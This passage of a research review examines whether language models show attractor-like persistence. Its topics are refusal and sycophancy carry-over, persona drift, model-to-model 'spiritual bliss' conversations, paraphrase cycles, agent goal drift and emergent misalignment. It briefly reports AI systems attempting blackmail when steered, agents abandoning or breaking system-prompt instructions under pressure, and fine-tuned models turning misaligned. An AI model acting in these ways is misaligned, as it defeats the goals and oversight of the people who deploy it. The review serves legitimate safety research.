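Differences between topics could produce the whole effect. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests on half of the topics and 10% on the other half, and that within a topic each response is independent of the last. After a refusal, the topic is probably one with a high refusal rate, so the chance of another refusal on the same topic is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The chance that an answer follows an answer is also 0.82. The trace is therefore 1.64, which is higher than either measured value for refusal, even though nothing carries over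 from turn to turn.

In one check, the researchers shuffled the questions. In another, they kept the similarity ordering but compared the same question after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it. The second check used only Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the other figures are averages over three models.

| Behaviour and dataset | Trace, similar questions in a row | Trace, shuffled | Sum of staying probabilities, same question |
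|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Shuffling nearly removes the effect, but neighbouring questions then no longer resemble each other, and the earlier answers are less relevant to the current question. Simhi and colleagues think the lower relevance is the more likely explanation and conclude that carry-over needs a coherent conversation.

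The same-question check helps to separate these explanations, because the conversation stays fairly coherent while the question is identical. Most of the excess over 1 disappears for refusal, which suggests that it came mainly from the questions, but most of it remains for sycophancy, so the carry-over there looks more genuine. However, the check used only 200 questions instead of up to 5,000, so neighbouring questions were probably less alike, and the paper gives no error margins for it.

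Even the highest refusal figure, 1.17, implies an influence of 17 points after one turn and about 3 after two.

### The "geometric trap"

Simhi and colleagues also compared persistence with the arrangement of activations. For each model and dataset, they averaged the activations at the first token of answers, separately for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was between 34° and 67° for refusal and between 6° and 14° for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, those with larger angles tended to have higher traces (a rank correlation of 0.78). They call this a geometric trap, in which gaps between regions of activation space confine the model to its past behaviour.

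The shuffled conversations are strong evidence against a trap. Shuffling the questions hardly changed the angles. For Llama on SORRY-Bench, the angle was 67° before and 69° after. If a wide angle kept a model refusing, refusal should have stayed persistent after the shuffle, but its average trace fell almost to 1. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that refusals begin very differently from answers, which makes the angle large, and that similar requests tend to get the same treatment, which makes the trace high.

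The second piece of evidence for a trap is that when the model switched behaviour, its activations turned only about 77% of the full angle on average. Simhi and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a remnant of the previous state. But a model is most likely to switch on borderline questions, which may well produce intermediate activations whatever came before. The pattern across datasets doesn't fit a trap very well either, since activations turned 94% of the way on SORRY-Bench, where behaviour was among the most persistent. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation does not establish a cause.

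### Setting the earlier turns on purpose

An experimenter can avoid the problem of similar questions by keeping a request fixed and varying what comes before it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) did this with nine commercial models and 60 requests for a negative opinion about some type of institution. In one condition, the model first refused an unrelated request. This refusal made five models less likely to comply with the fixed request, by 12 to 31 percentage points, but made Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more likely to comply, by 17 and 11 points.

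A tendency to stay in the same state can't explain the results for the two Opus models. It also can't explain the results of another of Jordan's conditions, in which the model first answered a harmless question on the same topic. If compliance carried over, answering that question should have raised the compliance rate, but the rate fell on all nine models, from 29% to 11% on Opus 5. The requests all come from one narrow family, so the sizes of these effects may not generalise, but earlier turns clearly affect refusals in ways that a single persistence score wouldn't show.

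Sycophancy showed more carry-over in the same-question check. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) examined how to undo it. A simulated user insisted increasingly strongly on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked the model to ignore that pressure and answer factually. For Mistral 7B on the MMLU-Pro test, the probability of the wrong answer was 9% with no pressure, 92% under pressure and still 75% after the request to ignore it.

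Shnaidman calls the remaining effect "sycophancy hysteresis". This is a looser sense of "hysteresis" than the one used for systems with two stable states, because the text that caused the effect is still in the context. The experiment ran both tests on all seven models.

| Attempted remedy | Combinations that recovered fully |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 of 14 |
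| The user admits the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| The model checks its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| The experimenter deletes the turns with pressure | 14 of 14 |

The result in the last row is almost guaranteed, because without those turns the model receives nearly the same text as it would have without any pressure, and the text determines its activations. The partial deletions are more informative. In five of the worst-affected combinations, the excess probability of the wrong answer was 0.46 with the full history, 0.41 without the most insistent turn, 0.28 without the two most insistent turns, and 0.00 without any of them. The effect shrank with each deletion, although averaging over 500 questions per combination could hide sudden switches on individual questions.

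The deleted turns contained the model's own replies as well as the user's claims, and Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate their effects. This distinction matters for the attractor hypothesis because if the wrong answer survived when only the user's messages were deleted, the model's own text would be sustaining it. New information could override the history. Adding trusted evidence for the right answer, without deleting anything, raised accuracy from 37% to 93%.

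### What the slope of drift means

*Drift No More?*, whose rule for bounded drift appeared in the previous section, makes a more direct argument for a restoring force. In one of its tasks, a model repeatedly rewrites a passage as three academic bullet points while the user asks for an increasingly informal style. The researchers compare the model's token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1 and fit a straight line to the change in the divergence D from one turn to the next:

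D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise

A negative slope b means that high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The paper interprets this as a restoring force.

But a divergence that is just a constant plus fresh noise also gives a negative slope. Write D(t) = m + e(t), where m is the constant and e(t) is the noise, with variance σ². The change is then e(t+1) − e(t). Its covariance with D(t) is −σ², because only e(t) appears in both, and the variance of D(t) is σ². The slope is the first divided by the second:

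b = −σ² / σ² = −1

The change has a variance of 2σ², so the line explains half of it, giving an R² of 0.5.

More generally, a share 1 + b of any deviation survives to the next turn.

| Slope | What happens to a deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | All of it stays, and new ones add to it, so D wanders without limit |
| −0.1 | 90% survives each turn, so it halves in about 6.6 turns |
| −1 | Nothing survives, as with fresh noise |
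| Between −1 and −2 | It changes sign and shrinks |
| Below −2 | It changes sign and grows |

A slope a little below 0, such as −0.1, would be the clearest sign of a state that persists and slowly returns. Without reminders, the fitted slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1 compared with itself, −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two fits have slopes near −1 and an R² of 0.49, which is almost exactly what independent noise would give.

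With reminders of the original task, the slopes were −1.25, −1.01 and −2.44. These fits are probably very imprecise. Taken literally, the last slope means that every deviation reverses and grows by 44% at the next turn, so there would be no stable level. Each fit seems to use only the seven changes between a conversation's eight turns. In a series this short, even a random walk would usually produce a negative slope, often around −0.5.

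A slope near −1 doesn't rule out persistence either. Suppose the model has a slowly changing state that keeps 90% of any deviation each turn, but half of the variance in D is measurement noise. The regression would give a slope of −0.55 instead of −0.1. An experimenter could avoid these problems by copying a conversation partway through, replacing a reply in one copy with an unusually divergent one, and sending both copies the same messages from then on. The gap between the copies, averaged over many repetitions, would show how much of a disturbance survives each turn.

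*Drift No More?* also found that reminders lowered the average divergence by 6–12% in simulated customer-service conversations. This reduction matters in practice, but it could occur without an attractor.

### Internal states that follow the current role

If behaviour depends on a persistent internal state, that state should be visible in the activations between the times it affects behaviour. Two studies from 2026 suggest that models instead largely recompute such states when needed.

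In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They then had the model read a conversation in which an AI makes spiritual claims about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the classifier rated false answers about chakras as truer than the correct ones. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

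The researchers supplied this conversation as a script, so the change did not require Gemma to have written the replies itself. In another script, two AI systems argued about whether they were conscious, and the classifier's ratings flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Adding one exchange in which the AI criticised its earlier claims partly reversed the chakra effect.

These quick reversals suggest that the activations follow whichever role fits the current text. Attractors are still possible, since each change of speaker might be a large enough push to move the model into another basin. But the reversals show no sign of the delay that two stable states could cause. It is unsurprising that they are incomplete, because the chakra conversation remains in the context.

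Lampinen and colleagues also found a problem for any experiment that tracks a persona along a fixed direction. Steering along a direction that normally made the model more likely to answer "yes" made it more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. A persona score could therefore change because the direction has come to represent something else, even though the persona has stayed the same. Researchers would need to check that the direction still has its usual effect at each point where they measure the persona.

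The other study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging its activations over stories in which characters felt each emotion. These directions affect behaviour. For example, steering an early version of the model towards "desperate" made it more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario.

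The emotion activations mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words, and they changed when the speaker changed. In texts about two people with different emotions, the activation for one person's emotion rose again when the text referred back to that person. Activations at the last token before a reply predicted the emotion in the reply well (r = 0.87), and better than activations at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59).

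Sofroniew and colleagues then searched for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with no obvious emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They conclude that if a lasting state exists, the model either represents it non-linearly or stores it in the keys and values of earlier tokens.

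One of their examples illustrates the second possibility. A user says that a marriage has been going either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the later layers, the difference in "happy" activation between the two versions remained small through much of the description and became large just before the reply. This pattern fits better with the model looking up the earlier word when it produces the reply than with a state that sustains itself from token to token, which would not need to fade and then return.

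### How the cache carries a state without an attractor

The attention cache makes this kind of lookup possible. Pakniyat proves that new tokens never alter old entries, so an entry lasts for as long as the software keeps it, without needing attractor dynamics to stabilise it.

Suppose that one cached entry records an assigned persona with the value 1, that all other entries have the value 0, and that every later token gives the persona entry an attention weight of 0.8. Each token then reads

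0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The persona signal looks perfectly stable, but it never recovers if an experimenter changes the stored value. If the value is changed from 1 to 0.7, the reading is 0.56 at every later token. If the entry is deleted, the reading drops to 0 at once.

Under the strong tanh rule, by contrast, a value pushed from 0.96 to 0.70 returns to 0.96 in three steps (0.89, 0.94, 0.96) and stays there without a stored entry. The cache in this example has memory but does not correct errors, so it can preserve a damaged persona as well as an intact one.

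New tokens could add the missing correction, because each adds a cache entry that depends partly on earlier entries. If new entries merely copied earlier values, an altered value would spread through the cache uncorrected. If they instead moved it towards one of a few preferred values, as the strong tanh rule does, repeating this would create an attractor, and the persona could survive even after the original entry was gone. Beckmann and Butlin's edit to the cached replies of the "Aura" persona changed how the model described itself, so the stored values do affect its self-description. To find out whether new entries correct altered values, an experimenter would have to make a smaller edit, feed the model neutral text, and check whether the newest entries move back towards Aura.

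## Long conversations between models

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each receives the other's replies as if a user had written them, and the only outside input is the opening prompt. This setup is closer than an ordinary chat to the "effectively autonomous" system that Khona and Fiete require, so any attractor should be easier to see.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic connected two copies of the model with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages standing for silence.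 Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it emerged without intentional training. In automated tests that gave Opus 4 a task or role, including harmful ones, the model still reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. One of these conversations began with plans for a darknet network and ended in Buddhist phrases.

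But when the two copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual stage. The models therefore seem to reach the final state only when the format requires them to keep replying.

Later system cards show that the pattern depends on the model and the setting. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) covers 1,160 simulated conversations with each of three models, mostly in extreme scenarios such as requests for help with nuclear weapons. Spiritual declarations were rare, with no clear difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

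In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic again examined open-ended conversations between copies of the same model, 200 per model. Spiritual bliss appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of its conversations, and Opus 4.6 did so in 57%. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why they could not end the conversation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) has no section on such conversations.

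Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found the pattern in models from other developers. They ran 60-message conversations between copies of seven models and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign each stretch of conversation to one of six phases. They count the last two phases as spiritual bliss. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached those phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

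The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the pattern disappeared with that generation. Different definitions may explain some of the conflict. Anthropic describes the end state as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues require only "spiritual/meditative convergence". They also told each copy in the prompt that it was talking to another AI agent and should pursue "whatever emerges naturally". It will remain unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 has this end state until someone scores both sets of transcripts the same way.

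### Why the conversations might converge

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) relays the blogger Scott Alexander's proposal that small biases compound when two copies of a model talk to each other. Each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the message it received. If every message were 10% warmer than the one before, the warmth would grow about 17-fold over 30 messages. A human user would normally interrupt this growth. If the user's replies were only 80% as warm as the model's messages, each exchange would multiply the warmth by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and it would fade.

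Growth creates an attractor only if something stops it, as the tanh function does in the strong rule (w = 2). In these conversations, the limit may be that a message made entirely of emoji can't become much more ecstatic.

The proposal fits the gradual stages of the pattern, and it explains why models with different biases might end up in different states. But not every tendency grows in this way. When Ko and Geiping had two copies of a model discuss a controversial topic without assigned sides, their stated opinions settled at a level typical of that model instead of becoming steadily more extreme. Researchers could test the proposal directly by rewriting one copy's messages to be slightly less warm than the ones they answer, then checking whether the conversation still reaches bliss.

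Claude might instead prefer this state and steer towards it. Opus 4 described the transcripts as positive and joyous when Anthropic showed them to it, but this is weak evidence, since a model might describe many pleasant conversations that way. In addition, the copies that could leave the conversation did so before the spiritual stage, which would be odd if they were aiming for it.

The endings of conversations between newer models suggest a simpler cause, which is that the format requires another message even after the conversation is over. In one exchange between copies of Mythos Preview, one copy wrote that it would let the next symbol be the last word. The other replied with a symbol, and the goodbyes continued. This could explain why so many conversations become repetitive, but not why Opus 4's conversations turned to spiritual themes.

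### Where each model's debates end

Ko and Geiping studied conversations on more ordinary subjects, in which two copies of a model debated one of 20 controversial topics, such as free college tuition, for 20 turns. One copy argued in favour and the other against. The researchers converted each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences would reflect the model more than the subject. Debates on the same topic started from the same opening message, but different models moved towards different regions of the embedding space. Each model moved towards a similar region when the researchers repeated some debates with new random seeds, and when neither copy had a side to defend.

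To measure how distinct the regions are, Ko and Geiping compare a model A with the model B whose final replies lie nearest:

S(A) = (average squared distance between A's final replies and B's) / W(A)

Here W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final replies from their centre. The scores range from 1.5 for Nemotron to 4.1 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as evidence that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour.

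However, the score can't fall below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance D² between their centres. The formula is therefore the same as

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

Two models whose final replies had identical distributions would score 2. Four of the eight models score below that, which can happen when a model's nearest neighbour has a much smaller spread than its own. The published figures imply that D² is about 0.3 to 1.1 times W(A), so the regions are broad compared with the distances between them.

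Silhouette scores are further evidence that the differences between models are real. These scores run from −1 to 1 and measure whether points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the final replies by model gave a score of 0.066, which is small but higher than random labels would produce (p < 0.001).

The debates also don't converge as they would if they were approaching a small attractor. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank for three models but grew for five. For Claude Opus, which had only 10 turns because of its cost, the spread grew 2.6-fold. Each model may develop a recognisable style while its debates on different topics move apart. Twenty turns may also be too few to reveal a final state. Ko and Geiping measured the text rather than the model's activations, so similar replies could come from different internal states.

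### What happens when different models meet

When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated itself. The effect ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to roughly zero for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash.

The pull was often unequal. Ko and Geiping measure how far a model moves from its usual endpoint toward its partner's, as a share of the distance between the two endpoints. A score of 0 means the model ended where it does when talking to a copy of itself, and a score of 1 means it reached its partner's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku had the lowest average score, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.67, although nano had only one partner.

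Random variation inflates these scores. Suppose two models don't influence each other, and their final replies vary at random around the same centre by the same amount. Each model's new endpoint will then typically be about halfway along the line between the two old ones, giving a score of about 0.5, because the old endpoint was partly due to chance and a new one is likely to be less extreme in that direction. The 23.6% reduction in distance isn't inflated this way, because random variation affects both distances equally.

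Noise is also unlikely to explain why GPT-4o mini moved much further towards Claude Haiku than Haiku moved towards it. Haiku's endpoints vary about twice as much across topics, so noise should make Haiku appear the easier one to move. The text also supports a real influence, because Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more with Haiku than with copies of themselves.

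Even so, a model can move towards its partner without having an attractor, because each reply responds to what the partner just wrote. A stronger test would be to replace the partner with a copy of the model halfway through the debate. If the model has its own attractor, the conversation should then move to the region where its debates with itself usually end.

### Paraphrases that repeat every two steps

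The clearest limit cycle comes from a much simpler loop, in which a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran this loop for 15 rounds, starting from a given text. Because the model receives only the latest version, the text is the entire state, and the loop fits the definition of a dynamical system almost exactly.

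Each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier. In one example, a sentence about the US Senate began "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard" in round 7 and "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection" in round 8, then returned to the round 7 wording in round 9.

Wang and colleagues measure the cycle with

τ = 1 − (average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂))

where Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the number of edits needed to turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect two-step cycle gives τ = 1. For English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B.

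A text that stopped changing would also give τ = 1, so a high τ indicates alternation only if neighbouring versions differ. In a test with a prompt that demanded more varied grammar, τ was 0.67, so versions two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average. A text and its direct paraphrase differed by 0.68, so the versions did alternate, but only approximately.

The cycle may have two steps because of the paraphrasing task. Suppose a model strongly favours two wordings of a sentence, A and B. It can't repeat A when asked to paraphrase it, so it writes B, and then returns to A when asked to paraphrase B. If the model must also avoid the version before the one it is paraphrasing, it needs a third wording, and the sequence becomes A, B, C, A. Wang and colleagues tested this and found a three-step cycle.

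The two-step cycle persisted when the researchers switched at random between four prompts and when they alternated between four models. It also persisted as they raised the temperature, until the output became nonsense. At each round, the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. This probably strengthened the cycle, since choosing a candidate at random weakened it.

They also disturbed the text by changing 5% of it after every round. Replacing words with synonyms barely lowered τ, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Like continuous steering, this measures resistance to repeated pushes. Testing for return would require making a single edit, in round 8 for example, and checking whether later versions go back to the original pair of wordings or settle into a new pair.

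Each sentence has its own cycle, because paraphrasing preserves its meaning. Repeated paraphrasing therefore removes differences in wording but keeps differences in content, much like a line attractor.

### A map of end states in DeepSeek-V3

In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) tried to list a model's attractors. Bricknell gave DeepSeek-V3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public dataset and ended each by asking the model to describe which part of itself felt "most alive right now". Bricknell then converted the answers into embeddings and reduced them to 50 dimensions. Four methods for choosing the number of clusters all gave five.

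A simple classifier could partly predict the cluster from the conversation alone, with an average kappa of 0.505. Kappa measures accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If guessing would be right 25% of the time, for example, a kappa of 0.505 corresponds to an accuracy of about 63%.

This predictability may be useful for screening prompts, but it doesn't identify attractors. DeepSeek-V3 answered only once per conversation, so its answers had no time to converge, and the conversations came from a dataset rather than from a loop of the model's own outputs. The subject matter clearly affected the answers. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one cluster was "sensual / embodied". A reader suggested repeating the experiment with a very different final question. If the clusters disappeared, they would reflect how the model answers the original question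 after certain kinds of text rather than a set of internal states.

### Applying the tests for an attractor

Of the tests that neuroscientists use, these studies come closest to meeting recurrence and convergence from different starting points. The paraphrase cycles show recurrence most clearly. The best evidence for convergence is that Opus 4 reached spiritual bliss in 13% of task-based tests, because those conversations began far from it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They argue that models reach the bliss region from different starting points, but the conversations in their main comparison all used the same prompt and began with "Hello!".

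Researchers have rarely tested whether a conversation returns to its earlier state after a disturbance. Kaplanski came closest by injecting foreign text into gpt-4o-mini's loop, but even undisturbed runs often diverged. To test spiritual bliss, an experimenter could wait until the state appears, insert a message about tax law, and let the two copies continue. A return caused by the copies' own earlier messages would count as evidence of an attractor, but the experimenter would need to delete the opening prompt, because its statement that both copies are free to explore could also cause the return.

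Even a successful result would describe the model and its conversation format together. With the weights unchanged, letting the copies leave the conversation usually prevents the spiritual ending, and adding one earlier version of the text to a paraphrase prompt turns a two-step cycle into a three-step one. The two-step cycle also continues when several models take turns, so it doesn't depend on any one model's weights.

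It is unclear how much of an end state persists once the models stop talking to each other. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished conversations in the context and then gave the models harmful requests. The share of safe responses rose in every model that had room to improve, and more so after conversations that had reached spiritual bliss. But the spiritual bliss conversations came mostly from three models, and a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer. The whole transcript was still in the context, so the models may simply have been responding to it.

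## Whether goals hold over long tasks and further training

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, are better suited to testing whether a model keeps working towards a goal. Free conversations between two models can't show this because the models have no task to finish. An agent's goal can come from its prompt, from something its activations represent, or from a disposition that training has fixed in its weights, and each source needs a separate test.

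| Where the goal is | How to measure it | What would show that it persists by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Change the instruction and see whether behaviour follows | The agent keeps pursuing the goal after the instruction is gone |
| Activations | Train a probe (a simple formula) to predict the model's choices, then steer along it | The probe's reading recovers after brief steering, with the text held fixed |
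| Weights | Test the model with an almost empty context, before and after further training | The disposition comes back once the training that changed it ends and neutral training follows |

Software often summarises an agent's context to save space, and the agent can easily lose a goal that exists only in the prompt. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes this compaction as one mechanism of goal drift.

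### Looking for a goal in the activations

The task-preference direction that Beckmann and Butlin discuss comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B thousands of task pairs, scored each task by how often the model chose it, and trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. In Gemma, adding the direction to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracting it from those on the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%.

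The direction's ratings of harmful and benign tasks reverse under the evil persona, so it seems to represent how much the current persona favours a task rather than a fixed goal. Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences that all personas share and found "no clear persona-independent preference attractor". They use "attractor" loosely, since they didn't disturb the preferences to see whether they would recover.

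They also tested single choices, not long tasks. No experiment seems to have found a goal representation that persists through a task. Researchers could look for one by reading the probe at every step of an agent's work, provided the direction still had its usual effect late in the task.

### Agents under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard test of goal drift in *Technical Report*. An agent manages a fictional investment fund, and its system prompt tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The stocks fall into two groups, so every purchase advances one goal and sets back the other. In one experiment, the agent was under pressure to pursue the other goal for 30 simulated quarters, through news articles and emails that contained no instruction to switch.

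The drift score measures how much the share of the budget that goes into the right stocks falls under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had final scores between 0.51 and 0.93. With the emissions goal, scores were between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other goal completely, reduced drift in every case.

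These scores can't show whether an agent returned to its goal after drifting, because the pressure never stopped and the shares are cumulative. An agent that bought only the wrong stocks for 15 quarters and then only the right ones for the next 15 would score about 0.5.

A second experiment came closer. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a means of reducing emissions later, and to switch back once the fund reached a certain size. In the basic version, the agent faced no pressure to pursue profit after the fund reached that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying low-emission stocks even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, or more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. However, the system prompt still stated the original goal, so Sonnet may only have been following that instruction.

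The transcript seems to have contributed to GPT-4o mini's goal drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message repeating a single token, drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies and tool calls with random strings, drift grew with the number of these replies. They conclude that agents imitate the pattern in their context, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

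### Drift taken over from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on models from 2025 with a score that can fall back to zero:

drift = ½ − ½·(A − B)/T

Here A is the amount in the right stocks, B is the amount in the wrong stocks, and T is the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is the share of the budget in the wrong stocks.

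Drift stayed close to zero through 30 quarters of pressure in five newer models, two of which were tested both with and without extended reasoning. The researchers then had each model continue from a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, with ten more steps to recover. They also built a second environment, in which the agent sorts a queue of emergency patients and has to put insured patients first.

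| Transcript that the model took over | Models that consistently recovered |
|---|---|
| Stock trading, with continuing pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Stock trading, after 16 quarters on a temporary goal | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Stock trading, after 32 quarters on a temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |
| Emergency queue, with continuing pressure | All except Qwen3-235B |
| Emergency queue, after a temporary goal | All except Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning |

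Part of the lasting drift measured in stock trading comes from stocks the agents already held rather than from a change in the model. After the 32-quarter phase, most models recognised the right goal and spent each new budget on the right stocks, but they didn't sell the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. But an agent that inherits $100 million in the wrong stocks and invests $10 million a quarter in the right ones would still score only 0.5 after ten quarters, although every purchase served the right goal. An agent can re-sort a queue of patients in one step, which may be one reason more models recovered in that task. The researchers suggest that the task was simpler, the simulation was shorter, or the models were more inclined to one of the values.

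Recovery in these tests isn't evidence of an attractor either, because the original instruction stayed in the context throughout, and in two of the five tests the pressure also continued.

Another of their experiments did remove the instruction. A model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions and had the same model continue for ten more. Because the system prompt comes first, changing it made the model reprocess the whole transcript, so the old goal could persist only through the text. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Sonnet with reasoning usually did too.

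This is the best evidence here that a goal can outlast its instruction. The agent had written the earlier decisions itself, so they count as part of its state, unlike decisions in a transcript from GPT-4o mini. Nearly every run followed one goal or the other completely, as one would expect with two basins. But there are simpler explanations, because the messages in the second phase also pushed towards profit, and a choice between two groups of stocks encourages all-or-nothing behaviour. Repeating the experiment with neutral messages would show whether the agent's own history is enough to sustain the goal.

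Dispositions in the weights also affect how easily an agent drifts. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke rules in their system prompts when the pressure to do so appealed to a safety-related value such as security. The asymmetry suggests that training has biased the models towards some goals, much as the permanent input biases the system in the tanh example.

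### What a return means during training

During training, the state that changes is the model's weights. They change only in response to data, so any return to an earlier disposition depends on the training data. Changing the data also changes the attractors. A fair test would train a model on one dataset to change its disposition, continue training on data that favour neither the old disposition nor the new one, and check whether the old one returns.

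Training a model on a narrow dataset can make it misaligned in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes, giving misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

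One explanation is that a model can fit the data more easily by becoming broadly harmful than by becoming harmful on one subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang's team also trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using different schedules for raising and lowering the step size. No schedule produced a model that fitted the advice equally well with much less general harm. They note that the runs may have reached one minimum, or several that all produce broad misalignment.

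How stable a solution is matters more to whether it is an attractor than how easily training reaches it. If a model pushed into the narrow solution returned to the general one as training on the same bad advice continued, the general solution would be an attractor, but only while that training lasted.

### Convergence on one persona

Training on different kinds of bad advice moves a model's activations in much the same direction. Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The directions of their activation shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights. This apparent convergence does not test for an attractor, because all three versions started from the same weights. Such a test would train models from different starting weights on the same data.

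The shared direction seems to have existed before the bad training. Nadaf found a small set of persona directions in the original model by having it read the same answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions also eliminated the bad advice the model was being trained to give, so the model may have been unable to learn a reckless character. When Nadaf removed the directions after training instead, misalignment fell by only 36%.

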